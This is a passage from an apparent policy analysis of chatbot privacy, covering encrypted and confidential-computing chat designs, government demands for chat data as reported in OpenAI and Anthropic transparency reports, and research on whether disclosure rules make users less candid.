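| Provider-held keys | Live messages and old chats | Possible | Possible | Can use the full stored history |
| User-held keys for history | Live messages only | Possible after a live flag | Possible when a user uploads a file | Limited to copies the provider kept |
| Confidential computing | Inside the enclave | Only if a user reports a chat or the system releases one | Very few | Mostly non-content data |
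| Model on the device | Whatever the model or app does locally | None | None | None |

The second design allows more monitoring than its name suggests. A provider could still check each prompt as it arrived, compare uploaded images with known abuse material and report a dangerous user to the police. But it could not search months of past chats for a pattern it had missed.

Confidential computing ends most human review of conversations. After the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI could still find the shooter's second account, but Meta could not have recovered a transcript if the shooter had used its Incognito Chat.

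US law allows a provider to choose such a design because section 2258A does not require companies to look for abuse material. LawAI, a legal research institute, quotes an appeals court's conclusion in *United States v. Rosenow* that providers are "free to choose not to search their users' data". Incognito Chat launched without image uploads, which avoids most of the problem for now, since matching known images produced more than four-fifths of Anthropic's child-safety reports. If Meta allows images, it will have to decide whether a match inside the enclave should trigger a report. The law is also unsettled on whether a company "knows" about a match that only its sealed software has detected.

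### Substitutes for reading the chats

**Checks inside the enclave** are the substitute closest to current practice. According to Christakis and Swire, Meta runs classifiers there that examine prompts and responses, and the model can also refuse by itself. It can direct a suicidal user to support, and repeated attempts to get around the safeguards can lead to a temporary block. Meta sets the thresholds but does not learn of individual refusals. It also designed the system to hide the size of the traffic between the enclave's programs, because a change in size might reveal a classifier's decision.

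These checks miss the same things as ordinary classifiers, such as ambiguous requests, new jailbreaks and plans disguised as fiction. When a company can read chats, a human reviewer may catch some of these later. The enclave also receives only the conversation that the app sends it, so an attacker who spreads hundreds of attempts across separate chats or accounts would be hard to detect. However, wrongly flagging someone does less harm, because a novelist, for example, would lose an answer without risking a visit from the police.

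Meta's white paper gives no error rates for these checks. NCC Group included an "output guard" model in its security audit of WhatsApp's message summaries, but a security audit does not test how many dangerous requests get through. Meta could publish such a test without reading anyone's chats, by having outside experts send dangerous and harmless prompts to the live service and count the mistakes.

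**Classifiers on the user's device** could examine a prompt before encryption. Apple proposed something similar in 2021 for photos being uploaded to iCloud, then dropped the plan after critics warned that governments could expand it to other material. A classifier that only warns the user preserves privacy, but the user can ignore the warning or tamper with the app. If the classifier reports to the provider, encryption no longer keeps flagged text private.

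**User reports** work well in messaging because the person who receives a threat can forward it to the company. In a chatbot conversation, the only person present may be the one planning the crime, and few attackers would report themselves. Reports would still help Meta find bad answers, and a worried relative might use them. Reporting a chat also gives Meta a readable copy, which the government could obtain with a warrant.

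**Aggregate statistics** could show that something is wrong without showing who is involved. Private Processing already exports counters, such as the number of requests and errors. A daily count of refusals by category might reveal that a new jailbreak was spreading, but it could not support a referral. The provider would also have to avoid very small counts, because they might point to a single user.

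The alerts in Private Safety Processing give only the type and severity of a problem. They would be less useful for consumer accounts, because nobody could check whether "violence, severe" referred to a planned attack or a screenplay. A provider might reasonably limit an account because of such an alert, but it should not call the police on that basis alone.

There is more evidence that confidential computing can run a chatbot quickly than that it can run one safely. Providers have published little about how well any of these substitutes work in live consumer services.

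### The case for keeping chats readable

The safety argument against encryption is that some harms are visible only to someone who can read the whole conversation. Christakis writes in his study of government access that a provider that cannot see a conversation cannot step in to prevent harm. Police are likely to cite Tumbler Ridge and an armed call-out in Strasbourg in April 2026 as cases in which chats mattered.

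Unlike an encrypted messenger, an encrypted chatbot can itself give someone step-by-step help with an attack, and the provider cannot inspect the instructions its own product wrote. The provider's engineers would also learn about new jailbreaks and harmful answers more slowly, because they could no longer study real conversations. Dangerous users may choose the private mode because nobody can read it, so the share of harmful chats could be higher there.

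### The case for making them unreadable

Privacy advocates point out that nearly all users have done nothing wrong. A conversation the provider cannot read is also much harder for a hacker to steal, a litigant to demand or a government to misuse. Barczentewicz, a legal scholar, accepts in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* that human safety review becomes harder, but thinks Meta made the right choice.

Christakis and Swire doubt that encryption hinders police as much as police often suggest, because officers can still use location records, device metadata and cloud backups. Their argument is more convincing for investigating crimes than for preventing them, since police rarely look up the records of someone they have never heard of. The Tumbler Ridge shooting also supports the safety case against encryption less than it first appears to, because OpenAI's staff had read the shooter's chats and the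 company still did not call the police.

Neither side can show how many attacks referrals prevent or how many innocent people they expose. Until someone can, it seems sensible to choose between encryption and monitoring based on how much harm a product could help someone do. A text-only mode for questions about health, debt or divorce is a good candidate for confidential computing. An agent that can run code for hours gives a malicious user far more help, so the case for monitoring it is stronger. Anthropic makes a similar distinction by requiring retention only for its most capable models.

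Providers also have a self-interested reason to prefer encryption. Many lawsuits against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew, and Christakis and Swire observe that a provider with no readable chats has less knowledge for a plaintiff to prove. But plaintiffs can still argue that the provider should have known, or that the design was careless. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, New Mexico's attorney general made a similar argument in a consumer protection case against Meta, alleging that WhatsApp's encryption limited the company's ability to act on reports of abuse. A company that chooses encryption should therefore record how it tested the remaining safeguards.

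Meta has not followed a single policy on encryption. On May 8, 2026, five days before it announced Incognito Chat, it ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram direct messages, saying that few people had used the option.

### Britain's notice to Apple

A warrant requires a company to hand over data it can already produce. Some governments can also order a company to keep or build the ability to produce data. The best-known example is the UK's technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. An agency still needs separate authority to access anyone's data.

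The British government gave Apple such a notice over Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud feature. The feature keeps the encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the protected data even when it receives a lawful request. Apple withdrew the feature for British users in February 2025. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* reports that the campaign group and three other claimants filed a legal complaint that March.

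For almost two years, the government refused to confirm that the notice existed. On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, ruled in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the government had not shown that confirmation would harm national security. The judges then stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

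The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and the text of the notice remains secret. The parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). On November 21, users outside the UK could still turn on Advanced Data Protection.

US law doesn't give agencies an equally clear power over chatbots. In 2016 the FBI used a much older statute to seek an order making Apple write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so the case never led to an appeals court ruling on how far such orders can go.

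No technical capability notice to a chatbot company appears to be public. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because the Apple notice stayed officially secret for so long. The British government also has little need for one while ChatGPT and its main competitors store chats in readable form. Incognito Chat is a more likely target, and ChatGPT would become one if OpenAI ever encrypted its consumer service.

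A notice would be hard to carry out secretly in a system like Meta's. If Meta changed the enclave's software to copy conversations, the new version would need an entry in Cloudflare's log before the app would connect to it, and researchers could ask what had changed. Meta could change the app instead, but outside experts can examine that too. Meta might well withdraw the feature in Britain, as Apple did, and British users would then have to return to chats that Meta can read.

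## Publishing and reading a transparency report

Most government demands for chats never become public, so outsiders have to judge a provider largely by its transparency report. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a short report for each half-year, with a table of requests, a few definitions and usually a note on national security.

### OpenAI's requests since 2024

| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Total |
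|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 37 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| January–June 2025 | 119 | 26 | Not given | At least 145 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

The figures for the first half of 2025 come from *Your AI Chats Can Be Used Against You* (2026), a privacy guide that cites OpenAI's report for that period but leaves out emergency requests. They fit the trend in the periods before and after, but are worth checking against the original report before relying on them. The other figures come from OpenAI itself, the latest from its *Trust & transparency* page.

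OpenAI received 309 requests in the second half of 2025, 4.4 times as many as the 71 it received a year earlier. It received 794 in the next six months, 2.6 times as many as in the previous six. The number of requests per half-year therefore rose about elevenfold in 18 months.

Non-content requests to OpenAI grew faster than content requests in early 2026, rising to 2.8 times their previous number (620 ÷ 224), compared with 1.9 times for content requests (146 ÷ 75). This may be because more investigators have learned that OpenAI answers subpoenas, but that is hard to test because OpenAI doesn't say which agencies sent the requests.

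### Requests per million users

More users normally means more requests, so the raw growth in requests is weak evidence that agencies have become more interested in chats. OpenAI does not publish a user count with its request figures. The available counts measure different things, but they still allow a rough calculation.

ChatGPT had four times as many weekly users in August 2025 as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. Requests grew by a factor of about 4.35 over roughly the same year, so requests per user rose by about 9% (4.35 ÷ 4 ≈ 1.09). User growth could explain nearly all of the increase in 2025.

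It cannot explain the increase in 2026:

1. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) puts ChatGPT's audience at 800 million people a week in November 2025. Dividing 309 requests by 800 million gives 0.39 requests per million weekly users.
2. ChatGPT passed 1.1 billion monthly users in 2026, according to Sensor Tower figures in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI's Cash Burn and Shrinking Market Share Reflect a Maturing AI Industry*. Dividing 794 requests by 1.1 billion gives 0.72 per million monthly users.

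On these figures, the rate rose by about 87%. The true increase was probably larger, because the 2026 rate is divided by monthly users, and a service always has at least as many of those as weekly users, which makes the rate look smaller. The two counts come from different organizations, though, so the result is approximate.

The risk to an ordinary user remains very low. OpenAI received one content request for every 7.5 million monthly users in the first half of 2026. But this average understates the risk to people whom agencies have a particular reason to investigate, and the reports don't show who those people are.

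### How often OpenAI disclosed data

A compliance rate is the share of requests for which a provider disclosed at least some data. OpenAI has published the figures needed to calculate it for at least three of the five periods. Its summary page for the first half of 2026 gives only the number of requests received.

| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
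| January–June 2024 | 18 of 29 (62%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | None received | 24 of 37 (65%) |
| July–December 2024 | 43 of 57 (75%) | 10 of 13 (77%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | 54 of 71 (76%) |
| July–December 2025 | 146 of 224 (65%) | 62 of 75 (83%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 209 of 309 (68%) |

The content rate seems to have risen, but the 2024 figures are too small to show a trend. With eight requests, one different decision would have changed the rate by more than 12 percentage points.

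OpenAI disclosed content, the most sensitive data, most often, probably because content requests usually come with a warrant, which leaves the provider fewer grounds to refuse. An agency can send a subpoena with a wrong email address or use one to request data that requires a warrant.

These rates are a poor measure of how hard a company resists demands. OpenAI disclosed nothing in response to 100 of the 309 requests in the second half of 2025, but it doesn't say how many of those it rejected and how many matched no account. A provider that spent weeks narrowing a warrant from three years of chats to one afternoon would record a disclosure, just like one that handed over everything the day the warrant arrived.

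Microsoft reports two of these outcomes separately. In the same half-year, it received 27,412 requests for consumer data, rejected 20.6% of them and found no data for another 13%. Lack of data therefore accounts for nearly two-fifths of the requests that produced nothing. If OpenAI used the same two categories, readers could see how often it refuses.

### Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI

Anthropic received far fewer requests than OpenAI in the second half of 2025.

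| Type of request | OpenAI received | OpenAI disclosed data | OpenAI's account figure | Anthropic received | Anthropic disclosed data | Anthropic's account figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 75 | 62 | 84 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 307 | 20 | 7 | 55 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preservation | Not reported | – | Not reported | 7 | – | 29 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's account figures probably measure different things. OpenAI counts accounts "for which data disclosed". Anthropic heads its column "number of accounts" and places it before the number of requests it answered, which suggests that it counts every account an agency named. Anthropic listed 55 accounts for its 20 non-content requests, or 2.75 per request. If the seven requests it answered were typical, it disclosed data from about 19 accounts (7 × 2.75). Comparing 55 with OpenAI's 307 would then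 overstate Anthropic's disclosures almost threefold. Anthropic could prevent this error by adding a sentence that defines the column.

Anthropic disclosed data for 35% of non-content requests, compared with 65% for OpenAI. That gap is wider than chance would usually produce with 20 requests, unless several of them came from the same investigation. Anthropic may be stricter, but it may also have referred more agencies to its business customers or received more requests that matched no account. Its report doesn't include enough detail to distinguish between these explanations.

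The difference in volume is also hard to interpret. Excluding preservation requests, OpenAI received 14 times as many requests as Anthropic (309 versus 22). At the end of May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market for AI assistants and Claude had 10.3%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. ChatGPT's share was only 4.5 times Claude's, but Claude had been gaining users, so the ratio was probably higher in 2025. Anthropic also sells heavily to businesses, and an agency can seek employees' chats from their employer.

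Anthropic's earlier reports offer little basis for comparison. The company received one non-content request in the second half of 2024 and provided no data in response. It reported no requests of any type in the first half of 2025, so the later increase to 22 can't be expressed as a meaningful percentage.

Anthropic has also been slow to publish its latest counts of government requests. In late November 2026, the newest report of these requests on its transparency page still covered the second half of 2025, although the company had posted its account bans and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026 by July. A provider should commit to a deadline, perhaps 90 days after each period ends, so that readers don't have to guess why a report is late.

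### Why larger companies' totals reveal so little about chatbots

Google, Microsoft and Meta publish reports too, but their totals are company-wide. Microsoft's consumer figure combines services such as Outlook email, OneDrive storage and Xbox Live, so it does not show how many requests were for Copilot conversations. Google's totals do not show how many were for Gemini conversations either.

Meta received 374,516 requests in the first half of 2025 and disclosed data for about 79% of them, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes charts of public data. About 46,000 were emergency requests. If agencies had asked for Meta AI conversations 500 times, that would have been about 0.1% of the total. Each of the three companies could make such requests visible by adding a row for its chatbot.

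The totals are still useful for comparison. Microsoft disclosed data for 66% of its consumer requests, close to OpenAI's 68%. But Microsoft disclosed content for only 5% of its requests, compared with 20% for OpenAI (62 ÷ 309). This may be because agencies that contact a chatbot company are more likely to want the conversations themselves. Geography may also matter, since most of Microsoft's requests come from outside the United States, where agencies may find it easier to request account details than content.

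It is less clear whether xAI, Character.AI, Perplexity and DeepSeek regularly publish counts of government demands. Anyone checking should look for a report specifically about requests for user data, because companies also use the name "transparency report" for content moderation figures, which may not cover police demands.

### National security demands

American law does not let companies publish exact counts of national security demands. Before 2014, companies could not report anything about them. Microsoft and others sued the government, which agreed to let them publish ranges, and Congress then wrote the arrangement into the USA FREEDOM Act.

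The ranges cover national security letters as well as FISA orders and directives, including those under section 702. The Act offers several reporting formats, and a company can use narrower ranges if it accepts less detail or a longer delay.

| Company | What it counts | Width of band | Period and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All national security demands together | 100 | One year, published after at least another year |
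| OpenAI | All national security demands together | 250 | Six months, with no added delay |
| Microsoft | Letters and FISA orders separately, with content and non-content orders apart | 500 | Six months, with a further six-month delay for FISA orders |

Anthropic reported 0–99 demands for 2024, affecting 0–99 accounts. OpenAI reported 0–249 demands for both the first half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, so the true number could have risen from zero to 249 between those periods without changing the published range.

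The account bands set an upper limit on how many accounts were affected. National security demands affected at most 249 OpenAI accounts in the second half of 2025, while the company disclosed data on 392 accounts in response to ordinary requests, if no account appears twice. Assuming the company counted correctly, large-scale collection from OpenAI under section 702 does not seem to have been taking place in that period, but the limit does not apply to 2026.

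The number of accounts affected matters more than the number of orders. Microsoft, for example, reported 0–499 FISA orders for content in the first half of 2025, but they affected at least 33,500 accounts, an average of at least 67 per order (33,500 ÷ 499). Companies that use Microsoft's reporting format must also wait 540 days before counting the first FISA order for a new product, so the latest figures could omit a first order for Copilot.

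A company that has never received a national security demand can say so. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, reported "None" for every half-year shown in its table, including the first half of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic instead use bands that start at zero, but this is not good evidence that either has received a demand. A company that reports "None" will alert readers to its first demand when it has to stop, so its lawyers may prefer a band from the beginning.

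Britain imposes similar limits. Microsoft may report demands under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act only in ranges of 500 and only after six months. In the first half of 2025, it received 500 to 999 British orders for content under Britain's CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. OpenAI US could receive such orders too, but its tables have no row for them.

### What the counts leave out

Readers cannot tell how many of OpenAI's requests came from the United States. OpenAI's policy covers its Irish and American companies, but its counts do not separate the two. At Microsoft, American agencies sent 5,587 of the 27,412 consumer requests, or about a fifth. The lack of a country breakdown will matter more in OpenAI's report for the second half of 2026, the first that could include European Production Orders. If the total rises sharply, readers will not know whether American police or the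 new European rules caused the increase.

Some European figures may appear elsewhere because the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, requires the companies it covers to report orders from member states. Automattic's report gives the number of disclosure requests by country and the median times for a first reply and a full response. The full response takes much longer because staff often have to go back to the agency with questions. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* and a similar document from Anthropic come under the same law, but they cover only some features of ChatGPT and Claude.

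**Type of legal process and offense.** OpenAI and Anthropic put subpoenas and some court orders in one non-content category. Oracle (2026) separates administrative subpoenas from grand jury subpoenas. Chatbot companies should do the same, and should name any agency that sends many administrative subpoenas. Readers could then notice a sudden increase in demands from Homeland Security, for example. Reporting the suspected offense would also help, although agencies don't always state it.

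**Amount of data.** OpenAI counts a request for one chat the same as a request for three years of chats. The difference in the amount of data will grow as users connect chatbots to other services. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarizes a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out there that AI agents may have access to private messages, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials. If the provider stores that material with the conversation, a single content request could cover all of it. A report should therefore give the typical period that disclosures covered and how often they included files or data from connected apps.

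**Reverse searches.** The Maine warrant would add one request and perhaps one account to OpenAI's totals, like an ordinary warrant for a named user's chats. EFF wants companies to publish the number of bulk orders separately. Companies should also report how many users' chats they searched, because the number of accounts disclosed leaves out users whose chats were searched but not handed over.

OpenAI's figures for the second half of 2025 rule out mass disclosure of content in response to a single request. OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in response to 62 requests. If each request led to the disclosure of at least one account that no other request covered, no single request could have exposed more than 23 accounts (84 − 61). Readers cannot tell from these figures whether OpenAI searched millions of accounts to find one.

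**Secrecy and challenges.** Neither company reports how many demands came with a nondisclosure order, how many users it told before handing over their data, or how often it went to court. Publishing totals would let readers test Anthropic's statement that it challenges or rejects defective requests, and need not reveal any particular case.

OpenAI's table of government requests leaves out its child-safety reports and police referrals. Christakis found in June 2026 that the criteria, volumes and error rates of referrals were "almost entirely outside public view". OpenAI has since disclosed the number of referrals for one quarter, but no error rate.

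OpenAI's report also omits civil demands, which the company handles separately. The table for the second half of 2025 shows that OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts. During the same period, a court ordered the company to give 20 million conversations to private litigants. A user worried about exposure would learn very little about this larger disclosure from the figures on government demands.

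Even a complete report would leave out chats found on users' own devices. The Daily Herald reported one such case in Michigan, in which a defendant's lawyer volunteered the search.

### A model table

The following table uses invented figures to show what a provider could publish for one half-year. It combines Oracle's categories of legal process, Microsoft's outcomes, Automattic's country figures and Anthropic's preservation count with the items that are still missing.

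| What to publish | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Demands by type | 40 administrative subpoenas, 200 other subpoenas, 30 court orders, 100 warrants, 20 emergency requests; 390 in total |
| Outcomes, for each type | Administrative subpoenas: 18 answered in full, 6 narrowed and answered, 10 rejected or withdrawn, 6 with no data |
| Accounts, for each type | Administrative subpoenas: 55 accounts named, 31 disclosed |
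| Country | United States 310, Germany 35, United Kingdom 25, others 20 |
| Suspected offense | Fraud 140, child exploitation 110, violence 60, other 50, not stated 30 |
| Amount of content | Median disclosure covered 21 days of chats; 12 disclosures included data from connected apps |
| Reverse searches, also counted above | 3 received, 2 rejected; 1 search of 90 million accounts, 1 account disclosed |
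| Secrecy and notice | 210 nondisclosure orders, 60 of them since expired; 95 users told before disclosure, 58 told after an order expired |
| Court challenges | 2 motions to quash: 1 granted, 1 pending |
| Preservation requests | 60 requests for 150 accounts; legal process followed for 70 accounts |
| Civil demands | 25 received, 4 answered; 9 accounts disclosed |
| Referrals for violence | 4,000 flagged users reviewed by staff, 150 referred; police considered 90 referrals well founded |

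A provider that receives few requests would have to adapt the table. Anthropic received only two content requests in the second half of 2025, and listing the country and offense for each might alert a suspect or breach a nondisclosure order. Such a provider could combine categories with fewer than five requests, or report the details once a year. It would still report national security demands on a separate line, in the ranges the law allows.

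A compliance team already sees most of these details when it checks a demand, so recording them should add little work. The police's view of each referral is harder to obtain because it depends on officers reporting back. The provider should also publish the data as a spreadsheet, keep its definitions stable, and mark any correction to an earlier period. OpenAI's figures for two and a half years are spread across separate files and a web page, so a reader has to combine them to see that requests have grown more than twentyfold.

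## Judging whether disclosure makes users less candid

Government demands directly affect very few chatbot users, but they could make many more people less candid. Someone who knows that police can get a chat might ask a vaguer question, leave out the important part or not ask at all. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful speech or inquiry because they fear being watched. Users who hold back might not get help they need, and they might hide the warning signs that providers monitor for.

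Each link in that argument needs its own evidence:

1. Users believe that the state can get their chats. Surveys can test this.
2. The belief changes what they type. To test this, researchers need an experiment or a public event that changes the belief, and a record of what people typed before and after.
3. They fear the state, rather than the company, an employer, a hacker or a spouse. A study has to vary who might read the chat.
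4. Their silence does harm. Someone would have to show that users went without help, or that a provider missed a threat it would otherwise have acted on.

### How many users know the rules

Disclosure rules can't make users less candid if those users have never heard of them. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, only 25% knew that courts and police can subpoena AI chats, and 43% knew none of six basic facts about how companies store, review and disclose them. *A new survey highlights risks of using AI for legal advice* (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2025) reports that half of the 1,000 chatbot users polled by the law firm Kolmogorov Law in October 2025 didn't know a subpoena could reach their conversations.

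The two figures aren't directly comparable, because DuckDuckGo also asked people who don't use AI. Both sponsors also have a commercial interest, since DuckDuckGo offers a private chatbot service and Kolmogorov Law offers legal advice. Still, a large share of users probably don't know that their chats can become evidence. KEYT reports that 65% of respondents in what appears to be the same law firm poll would be concerned if a court used their chats. That suggests how people might react if they learned the rules, but it doesn't show that fear is changing what they type now.

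Some people instead overestimate how readily providers share chats with the government. One woman in an interview study of reproductive health questions advised people in states that ban abortion to assume that their chats were "going straight to the authorities". Providers don't routinely send abortion questions to the police, so an accurate explanation of the rules might make a user like her more candid.

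### What users report holding back

The interview study *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct evidence of people withholding questions because of the law. Its 18 participants were Americans aged 18 to 45 who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Fifteen had withheld information such as their names or details of their health. One wanted to ask Copilot about miscarriage but decided not to. Another asked about period cramps from a separate account, through a private browser and a VPN, which hides the user's IP address.

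Most of the 18 participants were comfortable asking about reproductive health in general, but 12 felt differently about abortion, mainly because they feared prosecution. In states that ban abortion, six would avoid asking a chatbot about it and two would ask or had asked. In states that allow it, four would avoid asking and five would ask. The comparison is useful because the law differs between the two groups of states but the chatbots are the same. However, the numbers are far too small to establish a difference, and some of those who would avoid chatbots did so because they preferred more reliable sources.

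Kaleva and colleagues also describe a participant who kept her questions general and accepted that she would get general answers. Participants in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management* similarly used generic queries or avoided writing in the first person. Such users still appear in a provider's statistics as active and perhaps satisfied, even though they are getting less useful advice.

Other users move their conversations instead of censoring them. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), one interviewee used Claude for nearly all mental health questions because they trusted Anthropic's privacy protections more than OpenAI's, while others chose temporary chats or services that required no account. Sensitive chats could therefore fall at one company because users went elsewhere rather than because they stopped asking.

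### Whether the state is the audience people fear

The best test of whether users particularly object to the government receiving their conversations found no sign that they do. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 300 American ChatGPT users. Each person read 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their conversations, and rated how appropriate and how concerning each scenario was on 100-point scales. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user had consented.

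Changing the recipient from a hospital to a government agency lowered appropriateness by 0.23 points and raised concern by 0.69, but neither change was statistically significant. The margins of error allow for a difference of up to about three points. Sharing the chats to fight terrorism made no significant difference either. Consent had a larger effect. Collecting the data without telling users, instead of asking them first, lowered appropriateness by 4.15 points. Leaving in personal details lowered it by about two.

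This is good evidence that people dislike undisclosed sharing whoever receives the data, but weaker evidence about police demands, because a "government agency" could be a health department and no scenario mentioned arrest or prosecution. Random combinations also produced some odd scenarios, such as a hospital fighting terrorism. Participants judged what other people did with their chats, not what they themselves would type next time.

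In interviews and open-ended answers, users worried about many different parties seeing their conversations. Seven participants in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) worried about surveillance by the platform, and one feared that someone would report her political complaints. Of the 18 people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed, nine worried about government surveillance, 12 about companies selling their data and two about harm to their careers.

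*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Respondents often mentioned family members, and some wanted to hide their chats from a "snoopy spouse" or from relatives who knew their phone's password. Others mentioned courts, and one feared that honesty about mental health could lead to "the police showing up at your house". A warrant requirement would help with only some of these fears.

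### Privacy controls and what people intend to do

Kwesi and colleagues also tested which protections make people more willing to confide. Each participant imagined chatbots with four of nine privacy controls, one at a time, and rated how each control would change their willingness to use the chatbot. The researchers compared every control with the ability to delete a conversation.

| Control | Odds of a higher willingness rating, compared with deletion |
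|---|---|
| Delete account and data | 1.07 (no significant difference) |
| Anonymous chat | 0.71 (no significant difference) |
| Use without logging in | 0.46 |
| Turn memory off | 0.40 |
| Opt out of model training | 0.31 |
| Process chats only on the device | 0.25 |

The last figure means that the odds of a higher rating were a quarter as high for local processing as for deletion, but people may still have preferred local processing to no control at all. Many participants didn't understand it, and one thought it let them continue a conversation on another device.

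Participants found deletion the most reassuring control, but deleted chats don't always disappear immediately. Keeping the text away from the provider protects users better, but it may not make them much more candid unless the company explains it clearly. About one participant in six doubted that any control could protect them.

These findings all concern what people said they would do in imagined situations. The study also recruited only people who already used chatbots for support, so it missed anyone who avoided them because of privacy fears. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, partly fills that gap. About half never used chatbots. Six in ten of these non-users cited lack of interest as a major reason, followed by concerns about data privacy and accuracy. Pew didn't ask whether the privacy concerns involved the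 government.

### What people do when something reminds them of privacy

Behavior is harder to study, because only providers can see what most users type. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students complete tasks on a simulated ChatGPT. In the first session, the students showed little concern for privacy. In the second, a panel highlighted names, addresses and other personal details before the students sent a message, and they did more to protect those details.

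So a well-timed notice can change what people type, but some of the change could have come from practice, because every student saw the panel in the second session. The researchers also supplied the personal details, and the panel warned about sensitive information in general, not about police. A study of ten students can't reliably show how large the effect would be for the public.

Another test is how users react to real events. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh, 2025) analyzed 2.5 million posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found that awareness of privacy rose after security incidents and controversial new features, as Tran and colleagues report. But people can complain on Reddit without changing how they use ChatGPT.

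No published study appears to compare what users typed before and after a major disclosure about government access, such as the news of the Maine warrant in October 2025. Providers could do one, and it would be a much better test than another opinion poll. Anthropic's Clio system already uses AI models to find patterns in conversations without researchers reading them directly. The company could use it to check whether the share of chats about abortion, immigration or drug use changed after such news, with the share about cooking as a baseline.

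### What happened after the Snowden disclosures

Researchers have done this kind of study with older services. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor, that showed how the US National Security Agency collected data from internet companies. The news suddenly changed what many people believed about surveillance, which created a natural experiment.

*Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. After the disclosures, views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the method, and traffic that had been rising began to decline. Comparison articles showed no similar drop.

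Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. An early version of the paper covered 282 search terms in 11 countries. Searches that raters thought could get them into trouble with the US government fell by about two points on Google's 100-point index, or roughly 5%. In a later version covering 41 countries, health searches accounted for part of the overall decline, which suggests that fear of surveillance can also affect searches on subjects of little interest to a spy agency.

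Both studies measured behavior, a big advantage over the chatbot surveys, but neither could follow individual users. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had raised interest in terrorism shortly before the disclosures, so some of the later fall may have been a return to normal. A spike in views of the Wikipedia article on Hamas also distorted the totals until Penney excluded that article. Google's index measures a term's relative popularity, not the number of searches, and some users may have switched to another search engine.

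The 2013 studies make a chilling effect on chatbot use plausible, but it's unclear whether it would be larger or smaller than the one they found. Chats reveal more than searches and usually belong to a named account, which gives users more to fear. But Snowden's revelations of mass surveillance by a spy agency dominated the news for months, while most police demands for chats attract no attention. People also give up less by avoiding an encyclopedia article about car bombs than by no longer talking about a panic attack, so they may be less willing to censor their chats.

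### How much people still confide

The evidence that people keep telling chatbots sensitive things is much better. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Of the people Tran and colleagues surveyed, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive and most doubted that their chats would stay private. Even so, 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT, 27% had used it for mental health support and 13% for legal guidance.

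Knowing more may not stop people from using chatbots. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarizes a survey of people who use chatbots in group chats, which found that even highly aware users typically kept using them because they were useful. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* cites research in which people were less afraid to disclose things about themselves when they believed they were dealing with a computer rather than a person, although distrust of the technology may outweigh this in healthcare.

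These figures make a general collapse in candor very unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody knows how many people would confide if they didn't fear disclosure. The woman who didn't ask Copilot about miscarriage still used chatbots. Even a small effect could involve many people. If fear kept 5% of those 1.2 million from raising the subject, that would be 60,000 people a week.

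### Whether silence hides warning signs

The people whose candor matters most to safety monitoring may be the most sensitive to its consequences. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein et al., 2026) reports a survey of 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. About one in five (21.3%) had turned to AI partly because they were "afraid of what might happen" if they told a professional. One woman, who cared for a husband with Alzheimer's, feared that nobody would look after him if she was hospitalized.

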